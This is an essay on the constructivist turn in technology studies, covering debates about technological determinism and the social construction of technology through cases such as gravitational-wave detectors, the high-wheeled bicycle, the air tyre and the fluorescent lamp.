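# The constructivist turn in technology studies and the rejection of technological determinism

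## Technological determinism before the 1980s

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic, that it largely shapes the society that uses it, or both. Social theorists and historians argued for versions of this view from the nineteenth century onwards. In the 1980s a group of sociologists and historians rejected it. They argued that social processes, and not technical merit alone, explain a technology's form, meaning and success. This position, called constructivism, took hold in science and technology studies (STS), the academic field that formed in the 1970s and 1980s to study science and technology as social activities. Within a decade, scholars in the field seldom called themselves determinists, though they used the word to describe others.

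Discussions of technological determinism usually start with a sentence from Karl Marx's *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), in which the hand-mill gives society the feudal lord and the steam-mill gives it the industrial capitalist. Smith (1994), in the collection *Does Technology Drive History?*, credited Marx with launching the modern debate. Chandler (1995) observed that the case for calling Marx a determinist often rests on isolated quotations like this one, and that several of his defenders reject it. The example is also historically doubtful, because feudal lords may have held their power in spite of the hand-mill. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Marx and the Machine* (1984), pointed to work by the medievalist Marc Bloch which suggests that lords tried to suppress hand-mills because a central water mill made it easier to exact dues.

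### Two claims under one name

The political theorist Langdon Winner (1986), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, described naive technological determinism as the idea that technology develops solely from an internal dynamic and then, with nothing else intervening, moulds society to fit its patterns. This combines a claim about how technology develops with a claim about how it affects society, and a person can accept either and deny the other. For example, someone may hold that technology in general grows out of what came before, and that the small steam engine Hero of Alexandria built in antiquity followed from the mechanical knowledge of his day, while granting that the engine changed nothing in Alexandrian society. Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, noted that it was never more than an interesting toy.

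The system of interchangeable parts illustrates the reverse. The economist Robert Heilbroner recounted in a 1967 essay that manufacturers introduced the system in France and then independently in England, but it failed in both countries because it lacked government interest or a market. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. A historian who accepts this account thinks that the technique's development depended on governments and markets, but may still hold that the technique then changed who worked in American factories and how they worked.

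Each claim has a strong and a weak form. The strong form of the claim that technology develops by its own logic is that every society that develops technology must pass through the same sequence of techniques. The weak form is that existing knowledge and equipment limit what can come next, so inventions arrive in a rough order, while social conditions affect how quickly they arrive and how they are used.

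Winner stated the strong form of the claim that technology shapes society as two hypotheses: a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting all its patterns of life, and changes in technology are the most important single source of social change. Very few thinkers have defended this without qualification. Winner cites the anthropologist Leslie White as one who did. White pictured a culture as three layers, with technology at the bottom, social systems above it and philosophy on top. In the weak form, technology is one cause among several, and a powerful one in some areas of life. Chandler set a higher minimum than this for determinism, which was the belief that technology shapes a wide range of social and cultural phenomena and that human factors are secondary.

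According to Winner, the standard objection is that nobody knows how to isolate technology from climate, geography, population, religion, markets and politics and then show that it matters most. This is a good objection to the strong form of determinism, which ranks causes, but it does not apply to the weak form.

Much of the older literature also contains the autonomous-technology thesis, the claim that technological development as a whole escapes deliberate human direction. This overlaps with the claim that technology has its own logic, but development that nobody directs need not follow a particular course. Winner used the term "drift" for one version of the thesis, in which people commit themselves to innovations whose effects they cannot foresee and regard the accumulated result as progress.

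The political scientist Bruce Bimber, writing in Smith's collection, sorted the older literature into three senses of determinism. In the "nomological" sense, the past and the laws of nature fix the course of technology and its social effects, whatever people want. In the "normative" sense, people come to judge everything by efficiency and productivity until they no longer debate what they are producing for. In the sense of "unintended consequences", technologies have effects that nobody planned and that nobody therefore controls. According to L. M. Sacasas's review of the collection, Bimber found that only the nomological sense is both technological and deterministic, and he concluded, after working through the debate on Marx, that a theory of history which met its criteria would be implausible. His reasoning was presumably that norms of efficiency are attitudes people hold, so the cause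 is cultural, and that an effect can be unforeseen without being necessary. This result is a little too convenient, because it makes determinism implausible more or less by definition. What the older authors noticed about efficiency and unforeseen effects still stands, even if it has to be called something other than determinism.

### Heilbroner, White, Ellul and Winner

Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, treated both claims separately. On the development of technology, he first argued that the steam-mill follows the hand-mill because the conquest of nature follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". He gave three pieces of evidence: different people often make the same discovery at about the same time; technology advances in small steps, so that nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500; and many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what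 will be technically possible in twenty-five or even fifty years. He explained this pattern by two constraints, the stock of knowledge and what an age is able to make. For example, a working steam engine needs large iron cylinders cast with tolerable accuracy, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great trouble fitting piston to cylinder. Accurate casting in quantity needs a metal-working industry, which needs specialised firms, which need accumulated capital.

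Heilbroner knew of no empirical studies on the question and claimed only a plausible case. He had good evidence that some techniques cannot come before others, but this does not show that technology develops along a single avenue. Even if steam power requires accurate casting, a society able to cast accurately might not go on to develop steam power, and another source of power might have taken its place. By the end of the argument, Heilbroner had weakened his claim to a "roughly ordered progression".

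Heilbroner was more careful from the start about the effects of technology. The steam-mill required semiskilled or unskilled workers who came to the factory and kept its hours, and more intricate production required more elaborate supervision. But the Soviet Union had much the same technical base as older capitalism and called itself socialist, so Heilbroner thought Marx would have been closer to the truth had he written that the steam-mill gives society the industrial manager. Heilbroner also repeated a warning from the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan that engineers credited the typewriter with bringing women into offices, yet Japan had women office workers and hardly any typewriters. He settled for what William James had called "soft determinism", and only for a particular period. Under capitalism, market considerations governed which inventions firms adopted, and governments committed to laissez-faire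 did little to buffer the consequences, so technical change came to look like an impersonal force. He saw determinism as a problem of an age whose means of guiding technology were "still rudimentary". He thus attributed technology's apparent autonomy to a social arrangement, a view much closer to that of the later critics than his reputation suggests.

The historian Lynn White made a smaller-scale argument in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), that the stirrup led to European feudalism. A rider without stirrups strikes with the strength of his arm, but stirrups let him hold a lance at rest between upper arm and body and deliver the blow with the combined weight of himself and a charging horse. Fighting this way was expensive, since it took horses, armour and years of training, and the Frankish rulers of the eighth century paid for it by granting land in return for mounted service.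 White's evidence included Charles Martel's seizures of church land and the disappearance of the axe and the barbed javelin, both infantry weapons, from Frankish arms. P. H. Sawyer and R. H. Hilton replied in 1963 that he had drawn a long chain of doubtful inferences from scanty evidence. Their criticism applies to his dating and causal links, but it is less clear that White was a determinist, since he treated the stirrup as necessary for the change but far from sufficient. He wrote that the stirrup made the new attack possible but did not require it, and that a new device "merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter". He also pointed out that the Anglo-Saxons had stirrups and went on fighting on foot.

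Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, made the largest claim of the four. His *La Technique* came out in 1954 and appeared in English ten years later (Crabtree, 2022). By "technique" Ellul meant every method that people have refined for efficiency, including methods of administration and propaganda as well as engineering. He argued that technique augments itself because each discovery supplies material for further combinations, so progress is geometric rather than arithmetic. In his view, the preceding technical situation alone determines what comes next, and it matters little who takes the next step, since anyone with up-to-date training can. Winner reduced the argument to the claim that technique expands whenever three conditions hold: people everywhere are willing to seek and use new techniques, every technical field has organised groups working on it, and there is a stock of existing techniques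 to combine.

Ellul did not deny that governments choose which research to fund, or that a particular technique can run into a barrier. But his claim was about techniques as a whole, and he thought such choices were insignificant at that level. His main evidence was, again, simultaneous discovery. Winner objected that Ellul treated science and technique as identical, pictured knowledge as accumulating in a straight line when historians of science had found conflict and abrupt changes of direction, and failed to distinguish laboratory work from the practical use of discoveries. Ellul also did not show what would sustain the first condition, a universal willingness to adopt new techniques. Allan Dafoe later tried to explain it by competition between groups.

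Winner nevertheless thought the conclusion formidable, and *Autonomous Technology* is largely an attempt to restate it without the mystery. One of its two main ideas is the technological imperative, which holds that a technology works only if people rearrange its surroundings to meet its conditions of operation. Cars need factories, repair shops, fuel and roads. Heart transplants created a shortage of donor hearts. A society that chooses a device therefore also commits itself to providing whatever the device requires, often without knowing beforehand what that will be.

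The other idea is reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". Winner reported that American schools were neglecting writing because the multiple-choice tests for college entrance could not measure it. Large organisations do something similar on purpose when they control their markets, capture the agencies that regulate them, stimulate the needs they serve, or look for a new mission once the old one is over. For example, after putting men on the Moon, NASA proposed shuttles, planetary probes and space colonies, always arguing that the country must not break up the team.

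Winner chose these illustrations because they fit, and some fit less well than he supposed. He listed the American supersonic airliner among the projects that served the aerospace industry's needs, but Congress had cut off its funding in 1971. He also mentioned the molecular biologists who suspended part of their DNA research in 1974 and 1975, and took the brevity of the pause as a sign that nobody can tamper with the source of innovation. One could equally say that the scientists stopped, considered the safeguards and then decided to go on. Winner documented reverse adaptation well enough for it to be taken seriously, but he could not establish by his method how often it prevails.

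### Contingency and self-reinforcement

Later arguments depend on two further ideas, contingency and inevitability, which this literature mostly leaves undefined. A technology is contingent to the extent that it could have turned out differently under slightly different conditions. The philosopher Daniel Little, in *technological inevitability* (2008), cited Betamax, the video cassette format that lost to VHS, as evidence that nothing about a technology's development is inevitable. But whether an outcome was contingent depends on how one describes it. The victory of VHS may have been contingent while the arrival of some home video recorder was close to certain. The anthropologist A. L. Kroeber, whom Winner quoted, made the same distinction for the telephone. In his view, it was uncertain whether Alexander Graham Bell or Elisha Gray would invent it in 1876, or someone else a year or two later,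 but this made no difference to society at large because somebody was going to invent it at about that time. Anyone who calls a technology contingent or inevitable has to say which feature of it they mean, and over what span of years.

A process is self-reinforcing when its results strengthen the causes that produced them. The clearest case in Winner's book comes from the economic historian David Landes. Textile machinery created a demand for steam engines and coal. Building the engines and machines took iron, and making iron took more coal and power. Moving these goods encouraged the building of railways and steamships, which used still more iron and fuel and widened the market for factory goods. Ellul's geometric progression is also self-reinforcing, since a stock that grows each year in proportion to its size grows faster and faster.

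Landes's self-reinforcing loop depended on the decisions of mill owners and investors, and it would have slowed if enough of them had stopped buying. Self-reinforcement is therefore different from inevitability, though the two are easy to confuse. It also does not guarantee a particular outcome, because it can amplify a small early accident as readily as a real advantage. A technology can therefore be contingent at first and still become very hard to redirect later.

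### The turn of 1984 to 1987

Three publications changed the direction of technology studies between 1984 and 1987. In 1984 Trevor Pinch, a British sociologist of science, and Wiebe Bijker, a Dutch engineer turned sociologist, published a paper in *Social Studies of Science* proposing that scholars explain machines as sociologists had begun to explain scientific facts. Their main case was the history of the bicycle. In 1985 Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman published *The Social Shaping of Technology*, a reader whose introduction argued against technological determinism. In 1987 Bijker, Pinch and Thomas Hughes, an American historian of electric power systems, edited *The Social Construction of Technological Systems*, which grew out of a workshop held in the Netherlands three years earlier and gave the new approach its name and standard examples. Winner, who had wanted to correct determinism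 without discarding it, became one of the approach's sharpest critics in 1993.

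## From the sociology of science to the social construction of technology

Pinch and Bijker took their method from the sociology of science. Until the 1970s, sociologists of science had mostly studied norms, careers and rewards, not the content of theories. Those who did give social explanations of scientific beliefs usually chose false beliefs to explain. In 1903, for example, the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which other physicists soon concluded did not exist. A historian might attribute his supporters' belief to national pride, but explain physicists' belief in X-rays just by saying that X-rays are real.

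The Edinburgh sociologist David Bloor (1976) objected to this practice and proposed a "strong programme" for the sociology of knowledge, with four rules. Sociologists should look for the causes of beliefs. They should be impartial, explaining true and rational beliefs as well as false and irrational ones. They should explain both with the same types of cause (the symmetry principle). And they should be ready to apply their explanations to sociology itself. As Freedman (2005) stressed, the programme is purely descriptive. Its supporters try to explain why people hold a belief and do not say whether they ought to hold it.

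Bloor expected causes other than social ones to "cooperate in bringing about belief". A sociologist who follows him may therefore mention what physicists saw on their photographic plates, as long as she does so for N-rays as well as X-rays. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, read the programme more strictly. In their view, sociologists explain why people accept or reject a claim by looking in "the Social World rather than in the Natural World". The symmetry principle does not require this, since a sociologist can treat accepted and rejected claims alike and still refer to nature in explaining both.

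### Collins and the gravitational-wave detectors

Harry Collins, a British sociologist, turned these ideas into a fieldwork method he called the empirical programme of relativism. His best-known case was the search for gravitational waves, the faint disturbances of space that large moving masses send out according to Einstein's general theory of relativity. In 1969 Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced that he had detected them with a device he had invented, a large metal bar. *Three Forms of Interpretative Flexibility* (Meyer and Schulz-Schaeffer, 2006) recounts that he reported far more gravitational radiation than existing theory allowed, enough that the universe would have burned itself up in a fairly short time. Several other groups built detectors and found nothing.

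Collins visited the laboratories while the physicists were arguing. Collins (2016) recalled in *The book, the author, the community and expertise* that he did eight interviews in Britain and America in 1972 and fourteen more in Europe and America in 1975 and 1976. He found that the physicists could not settle the matter by experiment alone, for a reason he later named the experimenter's regress. They needed a good detector to find out whether the waves were there. People normally test an instrument by checking that it gives the right result, as a teacher does with a school experiment. But the right result here was a signal if the waves were there and silence if they were not, and the physicists disagreed about whether the waves were there.

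They also could not settle the dispute by inspecting one another's apparatus. Experimenting depends on tacit knowledge, skill that nobody can write down in full, and so, as Collins (2018) argued in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, the result is the only reliable sign that someone has done the experiment properly. Weber's critics took their detectors' failure to pick up a signal as evidence that he was wrong, while he took it as evidence that they had built poor detectors. He also suggested, in a passage that Nautilus quotes, that his own might be "operating in a more sensitive mode than ordinarily assumed".

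Collins's programme has three stages. A researcher first shows interpretive flexibility, which in science means that competent people can read the same results in more than one way. This flexibility soon disappears, so the researcher next looks for what ended the disagreement. To do this, Collins followed the "core set", the scientists most closely involved in the dispute. In the dispute over gravitational waves, he gave much of the credit to the physicist Richard Garwin. Earlier critics had only reported that they found nothing. Garwin published an article with no new findings that said outright that Weber was wrong, and his assistant later explained that by then "it was not doing physics any longer". Collins (2011) recalled in an interview that by about 1975 nobody believed Weber's claim except Weber himself, who died in 2000 without changing his mind. The last stage is to connect how a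 controversy ended to the wider society. Pinch and Bijker conceded in 1984 that nobody had yet done this for any contemporary science.

The regress may be easier to escape than Collins suggested. The philosopher of science Allan Franklin argued in 1994 that physicists could judge a detector without first knowing whether the waves existed. They could, for example, give the bar an electrostatic pulse of known strength and see whether the detector registered it. Collins thought that Weber could have held out longer by rejecting this kind of calibration, which assumes that such a pulse affects the bar much as a gravitational wave would. That is true, but Weber would then have had to explain why the two should differ. It is also hard to believe that Garwin could have ended the dispute if half the other groups had seen waves. Collins showed that the negative results alone were not enough to produce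 agreement, which leaves open how much they contributed to it.

### The high-wheeled bicycle

Pinch and Bijker thought historians of technology were making the mistake Bloor had found in the sociology of science. They cited a count of only nine articles on failed innovations in twenty-five volumes of *Technology and Culture*, the field's leading journal. A historian who studies only successes can easily treat success as its own explanation. Many histories of plastics, for instance, start from the fine properties of Bakelite, the synthetic resin whose process Leo Baekeland published in 1909. But hardly anyone recognised its value for about ten years, and the market for synthetic plastics got worse during the First World War. In 1918 war stocks of phenol, an ingredient of Bakelite, flooded the market, and the resin became cheap enough to compete with celluloid. Pinch and Bijker left open whether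 Bakelite would have become important without the cheap phenol.

Pinch and Bijker's history of the bicycle centres on the high-wheeler, or Ordinary, later nicknamed the penny-farthing. The pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a larger wheel carried the rider further with each turn. The rider sat high above the ground and almost over the axle. Pinch and Bijker called their method the social construction of technology (SCOT). It applies Collins's stages to machines, but the researcher starts by identifying the relevant social groups.

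A relevant social group consists of people who attach the same meaning to an artefact. Klein and Kleinman (2002) quote the strict wording of this definition in *The Social Construction of Technology*: "all members of a certain social group share the same set of meanings". One such group for the Ordinary bicycle was well-off young men, who rode for sport and cared about speed. Women formed another group and older men a third, though many of them never rode one. Membership does not depend on making or using the artefact, so even people who disliked bicycles altogether can count.

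The researcher then shows that the groups saw the same machine differently. Pinch later wrote that the Ordinary was a "macho machine" for the young men and an "unsafe machine" for women and older people. Bijker wrote in *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* that a woman's skirt could catch in it and she could fall a long way, while a young man could use it to impress her. He concluded, "There is not one artifact; there are many."

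These meanings affect the design because each group has its own problems with the machine and wants changes that would solve them. Someone who wants to go faster asks for a bigger front wheel, while someone afraid of falling asks for a smaller one. Builders tried many such changes, including safer high-wheelers such as the Xtraordinary (1878), the Facile (1879) and the Club Safety (1885), and manufacturers sold some of these designs. H. J. Lawson's Bicyclette, which in hindsight looks like an ancestor of the modern bicycle, failed commercially. Pinch and Bijker therefore described development as variation followed by selection, with several designs competing at once. A history that goes straight from the Ordinary to the modern bicycle makes the safer high-wheelers look like amusing oddities, although people in the 1880s regarded them as serious rivals.

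Next, the researcher has to find out how the flexibility ended. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* (Rosen, 1993) reports that stabilization took nineteen years. By then people took it for granted that a bicycle had low wheels, a chain to the rear wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres, and this design suited women, elderly men and racing cyclists. Finally, the researcher has to connect the groups' meanings to the wider society. The high wheel was a problem for women partly because a custom unrelated to bicycles required them to wear long skirts.

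### Whether "it works" is like "it is true"

The argument that takes the method from theories to machines has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In a scientific dispute, the evidence allows more than one interpretation until the scientists reach agreement.
2. Scientists can call a claim true only once they have agreed on it, so its truth cannot explain how they came to agree.
3. "It works" plays the part for machines that "it is true" plays for theories.
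4. Therefore the fact that a machine works cannot explain why people adopted it. Researchers have to explain how people came to regard it as working, by the same kinds of cause that explain why other machines failed.

Pinch and Bijker came to the third premise through a problem discussed by the sociologist Michael Mulkay. The fact that aeroplanes fly and radios play seems to show that the science behind them is true, which would leave sociologists no role in explaining why people believe it. Mulkay replied that engineers do more than apply what scientists discover. He also noted, following the philosopher Mario Bunge, that a false theory can support a successful device. Sailors, for example, can navigate well by treating the stars as if they turned around the Earth. Pinch and Bijker found the point about false theories unsatisfactory, partly because it leaves the device's success unexplained.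 They argued that success should be "the explanandum, not the explanans", meaning that researchers should explain it rather than use it as an explanation.

The premise has considerable merit. Nobody can say whether a bicycle works without having a rider and a purpose in mind. A high-wheeled Ordinary worked well for a fit young man in a race and badly for a woman in a long skirt who wanted to visit a friend. A historian who writes that the modern bicycle won because it worked better has already chosen a purpose, usually the one that the winning design served.

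But the disagreement over the Ordinary was unlike the physicists' disagreement over Weber's bar. The young men and the women seem to have agreed about how the machine behaved. Both knew that it was fast and that riders fell off it, but they differed over whether they wanted such a machine. The danger was part of what the young men liked. The physicists all wanted a detector that would register gravitational waves, but they disagreed about whether Weber had one. Once somebody has fixed the purpose, it is often easy to check whether a machine serves it. For example, a woman who had fallen from an Ordinary knew that it was unsafe for her, whether or not others agreed.

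Meyer and Schulz-Schaeffer based their criticism of SCOT on a similar difference. Two contradictory scientific claims cannot both be true, so scientists who disagree are under pressure to settle the matter. People who disagree about usefulness don't face this pressure, because they can use different designs, as airlines fly both jets and propeller planes. Meyer and Schulz-Schaeffer did find a regress in technology, since designers must fix a machine's features before anyone uses it, but only use will show whether those features were worth having. This regress is less circular than the one Collins described, because a manufacturer who guesses wrong can see the unsold stock and try again.

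Constructivists can answer that checking is harder than it sounds. MacKenzie, who studied the dispute over the accuracy of intercontinental missiles, wrote in 1989 that testers face a regress like the experimenter's. A test is informative only if its conditions resemble those of real use, and people can disagree about whether they do. Pinch and Bijker made the same point about cycle races. When bicycles with air tyres began to win, defenders of the Ordinary could have objected that a race track is not a road. Meyer and Schulz-Schaeffer accept this and class disputes over tests as disputes over truth, but they add that nobody started such a dispute over the bicycle. The third premise is therefore strongest for machines whose performance is hard to test, such as a missile that nobody has fired in war, and much weaker for bicycles, which people can try for themselves.

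People can also accept the same facts and disagree about their relevance. Meyer and Schulz-Schaeffer give the example of a 1960s dispute over artificial intelligence. Supporters of symbolic AI wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow, while others built neural networks, whose structure loosely resembles the brain's. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who favoured symbolic AI, published a proof in *Perceptrons* (1969) that a simple kind of neural network could not tell whether a figure consisted of one connected line or two. Frank Rosenblatt, the best-known builder of such networks, accepted the result but replied that people can hardly do it either, so it was no test for a machine meant to imitate them. Minsky and Papert, who had good contacts in the funding bodies, persuaded them that symbolic AI was the better investment. A few hundred groups had worked on neural networks at the end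 of the 1950s, but only a few projects were left ten years later.

The dispute reopened in the 1980s, with many of the same people and mostly the same arguments. This time the supporters of neural networks had working programs, including one that turned written text into speech in 1987. Minsky and Papert reissued their book with the proofs unchanged, but they lost the dispute. The revival had several causes, and the later programs were not subject to some of the limits that the proofs had established for simpler networks. Even so, the case counts against treating "it works" as merely a result of agreement, because the speech program worked before the funding bodies were persuaded and helped to persuade them.

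### Russell's reply

Stewart Russell published a response to Pinch and Bijker in 1986. He shared their aim of explaining technology socially but rejected their relativism, their use of relevant social groups and their treatment of science and technology as the same kind of thing, according to a summary of his article in STS Infrastructures, an online archive for the field. Russell held that an explanation of technical change must cover what groups can do about an artefact as well as what they think of it. He preferred labour process theory, which starts from employers' control over work. Workers may all detest a machine and still have no influence on its design, because the manufacturer designs it for the factory owner who buys it.

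Pinch and Bijker answered in the same year, in *Science, relativism and the new sociology of technology*, that they had "no serious quarrel" with Russell's general approach. They maintained that the study of science and the study of technology raise similar problems. Russell had also complained that their model of variation and selection leaves out variations that nobody ever built. They replied that, having given up the idea of a single line of development, they had found the model useful for tracing several paths at once.

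This is a fair defence of the model as a way of describing designs that existed, but Russell's complaint is more serious. A powerful group may exert most of its influence by stopping anyone from developing designs it dislikes, and a researcher who compares only the variants that reached the workshop will miss this. His point about power also applies to the bicycle. Women's fear of falling could affect what manufacturers made only if manufacturers saw women as customers. To explain why they did, a historian needs to know about incomes and firms as well as what the Ordinary meant to women. None of this supports determinism, however, because Russell wanted a fuller social explanation of technology.

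### How much merit explains

Constructivists' statements about merit can support two different claims. The first is methodological, that a researcher should not assume a machine succeeded because it was better. The second is stronger, that a machine's being better does not help explain its success. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second.

Collins came to separate the corresponding claims about science. He wrote that in his early work he thought he was proving that the physical world was a social construct, but that by 1981 he had concluded that nobody could prove this. He kept relativism as a rule of method. He did not allow himself to say that scientists believed something because it was true, since a sociologist who may say this is likely to stop asking questions too soon.

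A hard case for the rule came on 14 September 2015, when the LIGO observatory in the United States detected a gravitational wave. LIGO's instruments have arms four kilometres long and can register a change of one ten-thousandth of a proton's diameter. Collins had followed the physicists for more than forty years, and within three days he had decided it was the "real thing". As a sociologist, he still set out to explain, without reference to reality, why nobody in the mainstream doubted this claim when about half a dozen others since Weber's had failed.

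His rule is useful at the start of an inquiry, but it hinders anyone who wants to know how much the truth of a claim, or the merit of a machine, contributed to its success, because researchers cannot measure a cause they have excluded from the start. The rule also does not support the stronger claim. Even if the second premise of the transfer argument is right and scientists cannot appeal to the truth before they have agreed on it, gravitational waves can affect a detector whether or not anyone has agreed that they exist.

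When Pinch and Bijker wrote that success is what needs to be explained, they were making a methodological claim. They also wrote that the truth or falsity of scientific knowledge is "irrelevant to sociological analysis of belief", but their cases do not support extending this to the performance of machines. Cheap phenol helped Bakelite because chemists could already turn phenol into a useful resin. Doherty, Coombs and Loan-Clarke (2006), in *A Reconceptualization of the Interpretive Flexibility of Information Technologies*, noted that researchers had neglected how a system's technical characteristics might limit how people can interpret it. To find out how much Bakelite owed to its properties and how much to the price of phenol, a historian would have to compare it with equally cheap resins that failed, and would need to know what those resins could do.

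## How constructivists explain why a design becomes fixed

Several designs of an artefact may be on sale at once, with different groups wanting different things from them. Constructivists use the terms closure and stabilization to describe how this competition ends. Closure is the end of disagreement over what the artefact is and which design is right. Stabilization is the process by which people gradually come to take one form of it for granted.

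Pinch and Bijker hardly separated closure from stabilization in 1984, when they wrote that closure "involves the stabilization of an artefact". But the difference is useful. Closure is an agreement between groups, whereas stabilization comes in degrees and can go further in one group than in another. For example, racing cyclists might take air tyres for granted while engineers still think them a mistake. Closure can even come before anyone has built the chosen design, as happened with the fluorescent lamp.

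### Rhetorical closure

In rhetorical closure, people come to regard a problem as solved although nobody has solved it in the ordinary sense. Pinch and Bijker's scientific example is a dispute over the shape of the Sun. In 1967 Robert Dicke, a physicist at Princeton, claimed that the Sun was wider across its equator than from pole to pole. A flattened Sun could account for part of an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and Einstein's explanation of that anomaly was one of the main successes of general relativity. Another physicist, Henry Hill, then made a measurement that contradicted Dicke's. Whenever the question came up, physicists cited Hill. According to Pinch and Bijker, nobody explored the possible loopholes in Hill's experiment, and the experiment mattered more to physicists in general than to the specialists.

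Pinch and Bijker's example from technology is an advertisement for the Facile, one of the safer high-wheeled bicycles, which promised "almost absolute safety". They called this a rhetorical move, because engineers knew that the rider's height and forward position were dangerous. The example is weak because they described the advertisement as an attempt at closure but gave no evidence that it succeeded. They also had to rely on how the machine behaved to call the claim rhetorical.

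### The air tyre

The other mechanism is closure by redefinition of the problem, in which a group accepts an artefact as the answer to a different problem from the one its inventor had in mind. The standard example is the air tyre. According to an extract in Slate (2014) from Tony Hadland and Hans-Erhard Lessing's history of bicycle design, William Thomson patented such a tyre in 1845, but it failed commercially and was forgotten. John Boyd Dunlop reinvented it in the 1880s.

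Dunlop meant his air-filled tyre to reduce vibration. Solid rubber tyres gave a harsh ride, and the cycling website road.cc explains that the huge wheel of a high-wheeler partly softened it, while riders of low-wheeled bicycles felt the vibration badly. Racing cyclists on high-wheelers therefore did not accept that vibration was a problem. Most engineers thought the tyre "a theoretical and practical monstrosity", and the public laughed at how it looked.

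Pinch and Bijker report that spectators laughed when the air tyre first appeared on the racing track and were astonished when it outpaced all its rivals. Handicappers soon had to give high-wheelers a considerable start against low-wheeled bicycles with air tyres. In 1890 R. J. Mecredy used the new tyre to win all the National Cyclists' Union championships for safety bicycles, though the union still held separate championships for high-wheelers. In Pinch and Bijker's explanation, the tyre took on a new meaning for racing cyclists, as a solution to the problem of "how to go as fast as possible", without anyone persuading them that they needed protection from vibration.

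The air tyre seems to have won over racing cyclists because it was faster, not because people redefined it. Racers had always wanted speed, so their problem did not change; they discovered that a device they had dismissed would help solve it. Rosen wrote that the tyre presented racers with a new problem, but elsewhere in the same article he wrote that it solved the speed problem they saw in low-wheeled bicycles. The second account fits the evidence better. If the tyre had been slower, racers would have kept to solid rubber however its makers described it. The tyre's two meanings, as a way to soften the ride and as a way to go faster, may not have been physically separate, because a tyre that yields to a bump instead of lifting the rider over it gives a softer ride and also wastes less effort.

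Pinch and Bijker's account still helps explain why the tyre succeeded when it did, which speed alone does not. Thomson's tyre used the same principle but failed, at a time when there were no bicycle races to show what it could do. By the late 1880s, a group of well-off enthusiasts cared a great deal about speed and held public contests to measure it. Without them, the tyre might still have spread because it was comfortable, but more slowly. The account is least convincing about the general public. Pinch and Bijker wrote that speed settled the matter for the public too, but did not say why people who never raced should have cared. They also did not explain how the engineers came to accept the tyre, which they called "another story".

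### Clayton's challenge

This assessment accepts the history as Pinch and Bijker told it. Nick Clayton, who edited the Veteran-Cycle Club's journal *The Boneshaker*, thought that much of it was wrong. His paper "Of Bicycles, Bijker, and Bunkum" opened a conference of cycling historians in Nijmegen in 1999. Lessing, van der Plas and Ritchie, who edited the proceedings, *Cycle History 10*, called it a "devastatingly detailed" exposure of Bijker's inaccuracies. They knew the subject well but were not neutral, since they were pleased to see a specialist historian enter the academic debate. Clayton published his challenge in *Technology and Culture* in 2002, and Bijker and Pinch replied there, defending their approach.

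How much such errors matter depends on how the bicycle example is used. If it only illustrates a method, many errors are harmless. For instance, Slate dates Dunlop's tyre to 1886 and Rosen dates it to 1887, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. If the example is evidence that closure works by redefinition, however, some errors would invalidate it. If Dunlop had promoted his tyre for speed from the beginning, or if racing cyclists had welcomed it at once, nobody would have redefined anything, and constructivists would lose their standard case. A general defence of SCOT could not restore it. They would need evidence of what cyclists thought of the tyre when it first appeared.

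SCOT's concepts also do not prevent a historian from choosing the wrong story. Klein and Kleinman compared the 1984 paper with Bijker's book *Of Bicycles, Bakelites, and Bulbs* (1995). The paper explained the bicycle mainly through two groups of potential buyers, while the book gave manufacturers a larger role and added Parliament and advertising. Pinch reviewed the main criticisms of SCOT in 1996. The blog post *SCOT* (2005) quotes the first of them, that the jargon adds nothing "which good plain narrative history cannot do better". That is too harsh, because looking for relevant social groups leads historians to people whom older histories ignored. But a historian still has to find out what those people thought.

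### Technological frames and the fluorescent lamp

Neither kind of closure explains why a group sees one thing as a problem and another as a solution. Bijker tried to explain this with the technological frame, the shared way of thinking that defines a relevant social group. In Klein and Kleinman's summary of his 1995 book, a frame can include goals, key problems, current theories, rules of thumb, testing procedures and exemplary artefacts. It makes some courses of action readily available to the group's members and rules out others.

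Bijker had already used the idea in a chapter on the fluorescent lamp in Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992). General Electric and Westinghouse hurried the lamp out of the laboratory for the coming World's Fairs and released it in April 1938 for coloured lighting. It produced coloured light thirty to forty times more efficiently than ordinary bulbs. Within six months the manufacturers were also advertising it for white indoor light and praising its "amazing efficiency".

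This alarmed the electricity companies. For years they had promoted the two manufacturers' bulbs, and in return the manufacturers had promoted their products in ways that increased electricity use. A lamp that gave the same light for less power threatened this arrangement. The electricity companies also worried about Hygrade Sylvania, a smaller manufacturer that sold fluorescent lamps aggressively and soon had a fifth of the market.

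In April 1939 the two sides met for two days at General Electric's lamp headquarters in Cleveland. They agreed not to emphasise fluorescent lamps for general lighting until equipment could provide 50 to 100 foot-candles, a measure of the light falling on a surface. Ordinary bulbs gave an average of perhaps 15. Lighting that bright would use enough electricity to protect the electricity companies' sales. General Electric then issued a policy statement that nobody should present the lamp as a way to reduce lighting costs. No lamp suited to such high intensities existed yet. In Bijker's account, the two sides designed one "at the conference table" and General Electric produced it later.

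Bijker used the frame to explain how the electricity companies responded. They thought of themselves as educators of the public, with a theory of good lighting that they called the "science of seeing", so they treated the problem as one of advertising rather than asking for a new technical design. Their frame then changed to suit the new lamp. Two days after the meeting, their testing laboratory wrote that human eyes had evolved under brilliant daylight, so people would probably not be satisfied with dim light of daylight colour. Later in 1939 the companies proposed a standard way to compare costs that included fittings and replacement lamps, which often made fluorescent lighting look more expensive. The manufacturers accepted it without enthusiasm.

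The chapter is good evidence that a commercial bargain shaped the lamp, but it is less clear how much the frame adds. Each side's financial interest predicts most of what it did. Ward Harrison, General Electric's engineering director for lamps, worried that fluorescent lamps might last so long that customers would hardly ever buy replacements. He later argued that only much brighter lighting would bring in enough replacement business. The theory about the evolution of the eye appeared after the agreement it supported, so it cannot have motivated the agreement. The frame does help explain why the electricity companies turned first to advertising and only later to technical standards.

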